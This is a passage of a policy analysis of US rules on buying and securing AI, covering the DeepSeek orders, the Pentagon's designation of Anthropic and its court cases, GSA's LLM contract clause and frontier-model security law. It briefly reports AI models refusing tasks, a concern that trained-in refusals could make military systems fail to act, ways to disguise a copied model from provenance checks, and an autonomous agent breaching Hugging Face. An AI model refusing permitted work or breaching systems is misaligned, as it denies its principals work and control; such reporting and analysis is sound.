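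According to Mondaq, the clause does not entitle a contractor to more money or time when a new order disrupts its work. The contractor could ask the agency for an adjustment under the contract's general terms on changes, or try to recover the cost from the subcontractor. If neither works, the contractor bears the cost of an order issued after it signed the contract.

The answer might differ on a defence contract, because that order does not mention third-party products. The subcontractor could argue that the fine-tuned model is its own. But most of the information in the model still comes from DeepSeek's training, so the vendor would be wise to report the model anyway.

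### Proving which model a product came from

In the example, the subcontractor admitted what it had done. Cases are harder when a supplier does not know or does not say. Neither Wiley nor Crowell & Moring defines "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and the phrase could be read very broadly.

| Product | Does the civilian order cover it? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | Yes | Its name and network traffic |
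| DeepSeek's unchanged weights on an American server | Yes | A hash that matches the published file |
| A model fine-tuned from those weights | Almost certainly | A comparison of the two sets of weights |
| A different base model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Unclear | The developer's training records |
| Software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help | Unclear | Usually only the programmer's word |

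Hashes are of no use once someone has fine-tuned a model, but an examiner with both files can measure how far apart the weights are:

d = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₁‖

W₁ is the list of weights in DeepSeek's model, W₂ is the list in the suspect model, and the double bars mean the size of a list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so d stays close to zero. For two unrelated models whose weights are of similar size, d is around 1.4, the square root of two. The test works only if both models have the same structure. A supplier could also disguise a copied model by rearranging its internal units, which doesn't change what the model does, and the examiner would have to undo the rearrangement before comparing the weights.

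Nobody can make this comparison on a hosted model without the developer's cooperation. It also can't detect training on another model's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on answers from its own R1 model. A weight comparison would trace them to Llama and Qwen, but not to R1. DeepSeek put its name on those models, but another company could do the same without disclosing it.

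Proving that a model has no connection with DeepSeek is harder still. The web contains many answers written by DeepSeek's models, and any developer that collects web pages has probably trained on some of them. A supplier may certify that its model is entirely free of DeepSeek's influence, but it cannot know this. A buyer would get a more honest answer by asking which base model the supplier used, whether it deliberately trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and which records it checked. The Department of Homeland Security could help by counting only the use of DeepSeek's weights and deliberate training on its outputs as a connection.

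### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The second case involved Anthropic, a supplier the government already knew well. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

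The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute escalated. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that it had no statutory basis for this ban.

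The formal designations came the following week under two laws. The Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth used the urgent procedure for the designation under the 2018 Act.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Section 4713, from the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
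| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won, 2–1, on 25 September |

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, according to Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures*. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

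In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin also found that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, and the government had since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The official who wrote the memo had emailed Anthropic about the contract the day after the formal designation, saying "I think we are very close here."

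A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation under the 2018 Act. They accepted that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. According to National Law Review, they also accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" without reviewing every system that used Claude. MeriTalk reports that the majority relied on past refusals by Claude and on a dispute about its use in an overseas operation. Katsas reasoned that if Anthropic could train its restrictions into a model, a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed.

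The two courts saw the technical facts differently. Lin described the restrictions on the Pentagon's version as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The refusals in Lin's account involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit was more concerned about what Anthropic could build into a later model. Testing before each upgrade reduces that risk, for Anthropic's models and any other developer's, but cannot eliminate it, because nobody can test every situation a military system may encounter.

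Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, contractors cannot use Claude in their covered work for the department, even though Anthropic won in California.

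### Does a supply chain risk require a hostile actor?

Under section 4713, a supply chain risk exists if anyone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. No judge on the D.C. Circuit panel found that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas saying he had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. The deciding question was therefore whether good intentions make any difference.

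The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier's motives make no difference to the person relying on the product. A soldier whose system refuses an order is in the same danger whether the developer was a spy or a conscientious objector. The later law gives this some support because it refers to "any person", where section 3252 requires "an adversary". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" in its neutral sense of arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, training a model to refuse certain tasks is enough to count as manipulation. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds that a supplier should not keep a private veto over lawful military operations.

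Anthropic's best argument is that this reading makes nearly every supplier a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought "otherwise manipulate" should cover only acts like those listed before it, such as sabotage. If it covers any deliberate control over a product, Congress did not need to mention sabotage or malice. National Law Review points out that a software company could qualify as a risk because it can send out updates or cut off customers who do not pay. Henderson warned that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

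The words "any person" show that the law does not require a foreign enemy, but they leave open whether it requires bad conduct, because they could be meant to cover American saboteurs as well as foreign ones. The phrase "extract data" supports the majority more strongly, since a company can collect data without malice. On the text alone, the case is close. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind.

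A narrower definition would still leave the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Lin said it could choose any AI supplier it liked, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The designation mainly gave the Pentagon the power to keep Claude out of its contractors' and subcontractors' work. The Pentagon told the California court that its normal purchasing powers did not deal adequately with subcontractors, but it had not mentioned this problem in the memo behind the designation.

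### High-risk suppliers in other countries

Other governments have mostly developed these powers for telecoms equipment. The EU's 2020 toolbox on 5G security recommends that member states assess how much a foreign government could influence a supplier, and restrict high-risk suppliers in the most sensitive parts of a network. Because the toolbox is not binding, some countries excluded Huawei while others kept buying from it. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules on high-risk suppliers in telecoms and other critical sectors.

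Under the UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, a minister first designates a supplier, then separately directs network operators on what they must do about its equipment. The Pentagon took these two decisions together. In 2022 the UK government used these powers to require operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027, whereas the civilian DeepSeek order applied immediately. The difference in timing is partly reasonable, since replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing thousands of phone masts.

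In February 2025, Australia ordered federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, more than a year before the US civilian order. It did so through a general security direction to its own agencies. Such a direction is enough to control a government's own computers, but controlling what private contractors use requires further legal powers.

### Security gained and choice lost

The DeepSeek orders probably improve security modestly, with fairly small drawbacks. They stop federal employees from typing sensitive questions into an app that stores them in China, and they spare small agencies an investigation they could not do well. Agencies have plenty of other models to choose from. The main drawbacks are that agencies cannot run DeepSeek's cheap open-weight models in isolation and that contractors must spend time tracing where their models came from.

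The gain is limited because the civilian order names only one company. According to CyberScoop, it leaves out Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, which have also worried US officials. An agency could replace DeepSeek's hosted service with another Chinese one and still send the same data to China. A rule based on where a service stores data and which governments can demand it would cover all of these hosted services. It would not rule out models that run entirely on an agency's own machines, and the government could assess those models separately for backdoors.

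The security gain from excluding Anthropic is harder to identify. The Pentagon no longer has to worry that Claude will refuse an order, but the model that replaces Claude may refuse or make a mistake for other reasons. The Pentagon also gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". In April, while the designation was in force, senior White House officials were discussing working with Anthropic on its more powerful Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

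The ban also burdens contractors. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers a payroll tool that uses Claude, or an office program with Claude built in. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic's products altogether, even from work unrelated to the military, although the law would not require this.

Misuse of the power could also make systems less safe. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that its product was not good enough for them. Buyers need such warnings, and suppliers will give fewer if they expect to be excluded for it. The Pentagon can reasonably answer that it cannot build a weapon around a product whose maker objects to that use. That is a good reason to end the contract and buy something else, but the Pentagon can do both without calling the supplier a security risk.

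Governments could reduce the danger by keeping disputes over contract terms out of exclusion law and reserving the urgent procedure for products that may already be doing harm. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the missing procedure as harmless, reasoning that a reply from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's decision. But the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could have allowed the ordinary 30 days for a reply and still finished on time.

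## Writing requirements into government contracts

A government can set standards for AI without a general law by putting them in its contracts and buying only from companies that accept them. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other US agencies buy through. On 28 September 2026 it issued a clause on large language models (LLMs), GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October. If the benefits agency buys its chatbot through GSA, the vendor will probably have to accept this clause.

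GSA could move quickly because it issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing regulations. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, a deviation is essentially policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation through formal rulemaking. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations. Contracting officers, who sign for the government, can also add it to existing contracts.

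GSA introduces new terms for suppliers on its main catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule, by sending them all an amendment at once. According to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), which covers an earlier draft of the AI terms, suppliers would have 60 days to accept, and GSA could decline to extend the contracts of those that did not. A company that objected to the AI terms could therefore lose its other sales under the same contract.

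GSA published drafts in March and June, and companies objected to both. The table shows how the main choices changed.

| Choice | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | All "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Any LLM that will process government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data directly |
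| Contractor's internal AI | Included | Exempt only if incidental | Exempt if the government neither buys nor uses it |
| Foreign components | Banned | Acceptable if incidental and safe | Preference for American systems, with some relief for open ones |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four roles | Terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Incidents to report | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any that affects a company handling government data | Those that affect the LLM and may affect government data |
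| Accuracy | Commercial efforts to meet "unbiased AI principles" | LLM must be truthful and nonpartisan | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |

### Products and data

A clause that covers too many products makes companies report on tools that pose little risk. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in their work for the government. A firm writing a report for an agency might have had to list the tool that transcribed its meetings.

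The June draft covered only LLMs and exempted those embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and those incidental to what the agency was buying. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, found these exceptions unclear. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that a product calling a model over the internet can pose the same risk as one with a built-in model, but only the product with the built-in model was clearly exempt. The coalition also expected that unsure contracting officers would add the clause as a precaution.

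The September clause applies only if an LLM is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes directly into the LLM or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The chatbot meets both tests, but a payroll service with a small help assistant probably does not. If a product falls under one of the exclusions, the clause automatically drops out of the contract unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise, so adding it as a precaution does less harm.

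Because of its narrower scope, the clause does not apply when a consultant pastes the agency's files into an LLM that only the consulting firm uses, although the data may be in as much danger there as in the chatbot. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that a contract's other terms on government information remain in force. The agency should check that those terms stop the firm's AI supplier from keeping the files or training on them.

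Government data includes a model's inputs and outputs. The June draft gave the government ownership of outputs even when they drew on the contractor's own material. The coalition feared that a company could lose rights in its reference library by letting a model quote from it. Under the September clause, the company keeps that material, and most logs and other records about the system no longer count as outputs.

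But even a log that contains no case files can reveal an investigation, for example by showing that the agency's fraud team asked 300 questions about one employer last week. GSA's drafts used the term "government usage context" without defining it. The September clause defines it as records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, had suggested a similar test in July.

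The definition of inputs may not cover the questions that claimants type into the chatbot. It covers data submitted "by or on behalf of" the government, but a claimant who asks a question is acting for herself. The chatbot's answer counts as an output in any case. The agency could resolve this by stating in its order that questions from the public are also government data.

The vendor cannot use government data to improve models for other customers unless the contract allows it. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the data and anything it built specifically for the government, including fine-tuned weights. For example, a vendor that trained an add-on file on one agency's letters could not reuse that file in a chatbot for another agency.

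### Foreign components

The March draft banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, the ban would have ruled out almost every AI product, because programmers in many countries maintain the open-source packages those products depend on.

The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of LLMs that meet certain conditions. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists these conditions. An American company must develop and run the LLM, no foreign government may be able to force disclosure of government data, and no company under an adversary government's influence may develop or run the core parts. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source code, are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control. PSC (2026), another contractors' association,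 welcomed the decision to judge foreign ownership by risk.

The September clause still requires contractors to maximize their use of American AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Compliance is hard to check because "maximize" sets no limit on the extra cost or lost accuracy a vendor must accept before choosing a foreign model. An agency with a firm view should name the models or countries it will accept. The exclusion orders against DeepSeek apply regardless of what the clause allows.

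The vendor also has to disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the LLM at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign requirements. Many American developers sell in Europe and adjust their products to its rules, so the requirement could produce many harmless disclosures. The agency should ask what the developer changed, since a European privacy setting is very different from Chinese censorship.

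Under the September clause, vendors do not have to pass on the rules about foreign origin and control to suppliers of a "fully open model", which comes with its weights, code and training data, or an "open-LLM component", which is open-source software. The exemption does not cover an "open-weight model", whose developer publishes the weights but not the code and data used to train it.

This distinction makes some sense because outsiders can search published training data for poisoned documents, even if they miss some. But most popular downloadable models come without their training data, so the distinction will benefit few vendors.

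### Duties that follow the data

An agency's contract binds only its contractor, so reaching other suppliers requires a flow-down clause, which the contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The March draft went further by making the contractor responsible for any company that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI, even one it had no contract with.

In June, GSA proposed separate terms for LLM developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. Contractors could pass these terms on to their suppliers or collect attestations, which are signed statements that a supplier has met the requirements.

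*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes nearly opposite objections from Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia said the draft would shut open models out of federal contracts because the publisher of an open model may never receive government data and could not fulfil the terms. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold the platform responsible for models it does not control. If GSA had fully accepted both objections, nobody would have been responsible for an open model's behaviour.

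GSA mostly sided with Nvidia, whose executive Bruce Andrews had written, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Contractors now have to pass terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the LLM, but only to the extent that they handle government data. If the chatbot runs on a hosted model, the model's developer receives the claimants' questions and has to accept the terms. If the vendor runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer receives no data and has no duties under the clause.

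This approach misses suppliers that never receive the data but whose products could be used to steal it. The maintainers of LiteLLM, the library that attackers compromised twice in 2026, do not handle their users' data, so they would probably not count as subcontractors. The agency therefore needs separate terms on component lists and software updates. The clause also refers to the four roles from June, which, as Mondaq notes, it no longer defines.

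### What to report and when

The September clause has different deadlines for different events. The table combines those in Legal 500 and FedScoop.

| Event | Deadline for telling the contracting officer |
|---|---|
| The vendor plans a material change, such as replacing the LLM | 30 calendar days before the change |
| The model's provider announces that it is retiring a version | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
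| A change materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance | 7 calendar days |
| The vendor learns of a material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge |
| A security incident may affect government data in the LLM | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The June draft required a notice within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence". The coalition warned that this would overwhelm contracting officers with trivial notices, and GSA limited the duty to material violations. To reduce duplicate reporting, GSA also lets an existing cybersecurity report serve as the notice for systems authorised under FedRAMP, the federal scheme for cloud services, if the report has substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets it at the same time.

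Under the GSA clause's "actual knowledge" test, a vendor could benefit from not looking for violations. If it never checks its suppliers, it may have nothing to report, though it would probably be breaching a separate duty to make best efforts to vet them. The November rule on chip exports reduces the incentive to avoid looking, because it presumes knowledge when a seller cannot get enough information.

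The agency also needs to define when performance has "materially" worsened. Suppose the vendor runs 400 test questions each week and the chatbot normally gets 90% right. The typical chance variation in its score, known as the standard error, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If the vendor had to report every one-point fall, it would send many false alarms. A five-point fall would rarely happen by chance, so it would be a better threshold for a notice about overall performance. Particularly serious mistakes, such as revealing another claimant's file, need a lower threshold because even one matters.

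### Promises about someone else's model

The clause's main weakness is that it requires integrators (companies that build products on other companies' models) to report events they may not know about. A chatbot vendor that uses a hosted model, for example, does not control new versions of the model and cannot see the developer's security logs.

| Duty | Who can fulfil it with a hosted model | Who can fulfil it with a downloaded model |
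|---|---|---|
| Giving notice of a new version | The developer, then the vendor | The vendor |
| Detecting a break-in where the model runs | The developer | The vendor |
| Disclosing changes made for a foreign government | The developer | The developer, which may have no contract with the vendor |
| Noticing worse answers | Either, through testing | The vendor, through testing |
| Deleting data when the contract ends | Both | The vendor |

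Even if everyone reports on time, delays add up along the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells access through a reseller, which supplies the vendor, and each has 72 hours to tell the next. The agency could hear of a break-in nine days after the developer discovered it. If the developer and reseller each had 24 hours and the vendor kept its 72, the agency would hear within five days. It would hear sooner if the developer had to notify the agency directly.

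Vendors cannot always give notice of a change. When the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, a vendor that relied on the model could not have given 30 days' warning. The September clause has separate rules for emergency changes, but an agency using that vendor's product would still have needed a replacement that evening.

GSA eased some of the integrator's duties. When a provider retires a model, the integrator now has to make best efforts to offer access to the successor. If the government ends an order because of the integrator's breach, the integrator owes at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of removing the system. On a $4 million order with a 10% profit margin, it could still owe $1 million, two and a half times its expected profit.

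The coalition had asked for a safe harbour that would excuse contractors if an LLM provider refused to change its standard terms, disclose information or cooperate. This would be fairer to contractors, but it would leave the agency with no company to hold responsible and give contractors little reason to avoid uncooperative providers. A narrower safe harbour would be better, such as one protecting a contractor that had secured specified notice rights from its provider, tested the model itself and promptly reported what it found.

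The agency can avoid much of the problem by asking for these rights before it chooses a vendor. It could require a fixed model version for the first year, a second model that the vendor has already tested, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents in the vendor's contract with the developer. A vendor that cannot get these terms might use a downloaded model, which it can control, if the model is good enough for the job.

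### The Pentagon's framework for AI security

GSA's clause mainly protects government data, while the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 is also meant to protect the AI itself. Its Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to write a security and governance policy for all the AI it uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access among the risks the policy must address.

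Section 1513 concerns contractors. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text, which tells the department to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards and then write its best practices into contracts. The framework must cover:

- insider threats and staff training
- counterfeit parts, data poisoning and other supply chain risks
- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data
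- continuous monitoring and incident reporting
- commercial tools for monitoring and assessing AI

The section defines covered AI broadly to include any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, along with the source code, weights, methods, training data and testing software involved in developing and deploying it. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host covered AI for the Pentagon would have to follow the rules. If the Pentagon buys an ordinary commercial model, the definition, read literally, would also cover the weights and training methods that the developer uses for its other customers.

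The strictest requirements apply to the most capable models, which under the law need protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must build on its existing frameworks, including CMMC, its certification programme for contractors. Delaying or suspending CMMC could therefore also delay the AI requirements.

The department must also weigh the security benefits of its requirements against how much they would slow AI development. The law requires it to consider national security and American technological leadership as well as its own interests, and to tailor the requirements to each contractor's work. A company that only hosts a model, for example, should not need the same controls as one that trains it. But the law includes no method for comparing a possible theft with several months' delay, so developers and security officials could reach opposite conclusions from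 the same facts.

The law set a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress update to the congressional defence committees, but none for the framework or the contract rules. It does not require the department to publish the update, and it is unclear what the department has delivered since. Section 1513 places its duties on the department, so any new AI requirements for contractors would appear in the department's purchasing rules and in their own contracts.

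Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC began with the authorisation law for fiscal 2020 and was not final until autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI requirements would not arrive until around the end of 2031.

### Senate bill S. 5601

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a faster route on 29 September 2026. Their bill, S. 5601, would give the department 180 days from enactment to issue reporting rules for its largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and is not law.

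A company would have to meet two tests. First, it must have, or be seeking, Defense Department contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. Second, it must either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliates, or use a model from a company that did.

Covered companies would have to report known or suspected security incidents and describe how they vet staff, control access, manage suppliers, and protect models and weights from theft and tampering. They would submit this information with each bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. If they learned of an acute national security risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

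The second test would extend the integrator's problem to defence work. A company with $150 million in contracts for a planning tool built on a frontier developer's model would be covered, even if it did no AI research. It would have to report on protections for weights it had never held. The bill would work better if integrators could cite a report the developer had filed directly with the department.

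Under the first test, a developer with $60 million in defence contracts would be exempt, however much it spent on research and however dangerous its models were. Whether a developer is covered could also depend on whether the department counts a contract's maximum value or the amount it actually pays. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, but a company may receive much less than the maximum.

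As described, the reporting rules would reveal weak security but would not set a minimum standard. A supplier could truthfully report every 90 days that too many employees had access to its weights. The department could then refuse to award a contract, but it would need to decide what level of security was acceptable.

### Buying power and the freedom to decline

The main argument for using contracts is that large buyers can influence products sold to everyone. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's rules to affect AI security standards in the wider market and perhaps to become the norm. Wider effects are most likely from measures that a developer cannot easily limit to one customer, such as vetting staff or securing the cluster on which it trains its models. A promise to keep government data separate, by contrast, could apply to government accounts alone.

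Suppliers can also decline government contracts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026), which responds to the March draft, warns that excessive burdens could drive companies away and leave the government less secure. Some companies said in the summer that they might sell to agencies outside GSA. Industry groups have an interest in exaggerating this risk, and a warning in a comment letter is weak evidence that a company will leave. But the warnings continued after GSA made concessions. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* quotes the head of another industry group saying that parts of the September clause could still "hamper" technology companies from selling to the government.

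A reseller that makes most of its money from federal contracts can't easily decline the clause, so it will probably accept and hope its provider cooperates. A frontier developer has many other customers, and a contract worth at most $200 million may not be enough to make it redesign its security. The government's buying power is therefore strongest over integrators, which often have the least control over the model.

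A developer that refuses the government's terms can face consequences beyond losing the contract, as Anthropic's exclusion showed. That risk may make other developers more willing to accept demands, but it may also make them wary of starting to sell to the government. Exclusion was a poor way to improve security in this case, since the dispute was not about how well Anthropic protected its weights.

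GSA could use its buying power more effectively by negotiating incident and change notices directly with the few developers whose models most integrators use. Each developer would have access to much of the federal market at stake, rather than one vendor's order, and small integrators could rely on the negotiated terms. A developer could still refuse, in which case contract terms would not protect its model weights.

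## Applying safety and security standards to developers by law

A general law applies even to developers that turn down government contracts. Legislators writing one must decide which developers to cover, whether to require specific safeguards or only a result, whether developers should publish their plans or wait for approval, and who should write the technical details.

### Which developers to cover

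Laws on frontier models usually start from the amount of computing used in training. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

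A developer can calculate how much compute a model's training will use before it starts, so it knows early which rules will apply. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, because a developer that distils a stronger model may reach similar abilities with much less training and stay under the threshold.

SB 53 also has a revenue threshold, with its main duties applying only to frontier developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts universities and small companies, but also a start-up that has raised $5 billion and has nothing to sell yet, even though a thief may want its weights as much as those of a developer above the threshold. A threshold based on research spending, as in a US bill called the FRONTIER Act, could cover that start-up. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's original sponsors, says this approach also spares small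 innovators needless paperwork.

A law can instead base its requirements on a system's use, as the EU does with "high-risk" uses such as deciding who gets benefits. This covers a modest model in a sensitive job but misses a powerful one that its developer uses only internally. Requirements based on measured capabilities would reflect the danger most directly, but a model can't be tested before it exists, so a developer might not learn that the weights needed strong security until after training them.

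### Prescribing safeguards or results

A prescriptive standard requires a specific safeguard, such as approval by two people before anyone copies the weights. An outcome-based standard lets the developer choose the safeguards, as long as they achieve a required result, such as preventing a crime syndicate from stealing the weights.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security schemes for nuclear plants, chemical plants, health records and others, and interviewed 17 experts. One security manager liked the detailed rules for handling classified information because they left little to interpret. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one warned that companies do only what the checklist requires and assume they are secure.

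The chemical industry had 18 outcome-based standards. These suited the variety of its sites, since a rule requiring a perimeter fence makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals on an open campus. But someone has to judge whether each site's plan for meeting the standards is good enough, which takes skilled staff and is partly subjective. Small companies may also struggle to write the plan. Small healthcare providers struggled with the risk assessments required by US health-privacy law because they lacked the expertise.

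Many schemes combine prescribed controls with required outcomes. The payment card industry prescribes detailed controls but lets a company use a different one if it can show that the substitute achieves the same objective. A law on model weights could work similarly. The statute would specify the kind of attacker that developers must protect the weights against, a technical standard would list controls that normally suffice, and a developer could substitute its own controls if an assessor agreed that they were sufficient.

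### Publication or approval

A law that only requires developers to publish their safety plans is quick to introduce and needs few officials. Outsiders can compare the plans and criticize weak ones. But developers still choose their level of safety, and outsiders cannot recall a dangerous model after its release.

Requiring approval before release lets a government block a model, provided it can keep up with the reviews. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology comments on a proposal to make developers pass an assessment by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to assess their models. If five developers each released a model every two months, CAISI would have to do 30 reviews a year. A team that took 30 days per review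 could do 12 a year, so CAISI would need three teams to avoid a backlog. The institute adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

Approval at release also comes too late to prevent theft during development. Security requirements have to apply from the start of training, or earlier if they call for special buildings or chips.

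A technical standard may be weak or go without updates, whether industry or government writes it. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found gaps in the electricity industry's own cybersecurity standards compared with recognised best practice. An independent review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

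### RAND's four approaches

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to get developers to improve their security, and rated each on how well it minimises the burden on industry. The last column of the table shows the burden itself, so a high rating appears there as a low burden.

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress makes developers of high-risk models meet standards, and a new institute in the Commerce Department inspects and tests them | High | High | High |
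| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers meet tiered standards and pass outside assessments | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium writes the standards and certifies developers that choose to join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers choose their own practices, while government shares intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

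Only mandatory standards would reach every high-risk developer, and RAND thinks they have the greatest potential to protect against hostile states. Strict terms for authorising federal use may drive developers away, as they may under any purchasing rule. Certification has a similar problem, though developers might follow standards more willingly if they had helped to write them.

These ratings are judgements, because RAND found too little public data on companies' actual security to say which kind of scheme protects best. The high compliance rating for mandatory standards also assumes a regulator with enough staff and expertise, which several of the older schemes lacked.

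Whether to impose standards by law depends mainly on how much harm a theft or misuse could do. In 2025, RAND noted that there was little precedent for serious public harm from a frontier developer's poor security, which was a reason to wait. That reason weakened in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face.

### The European Union

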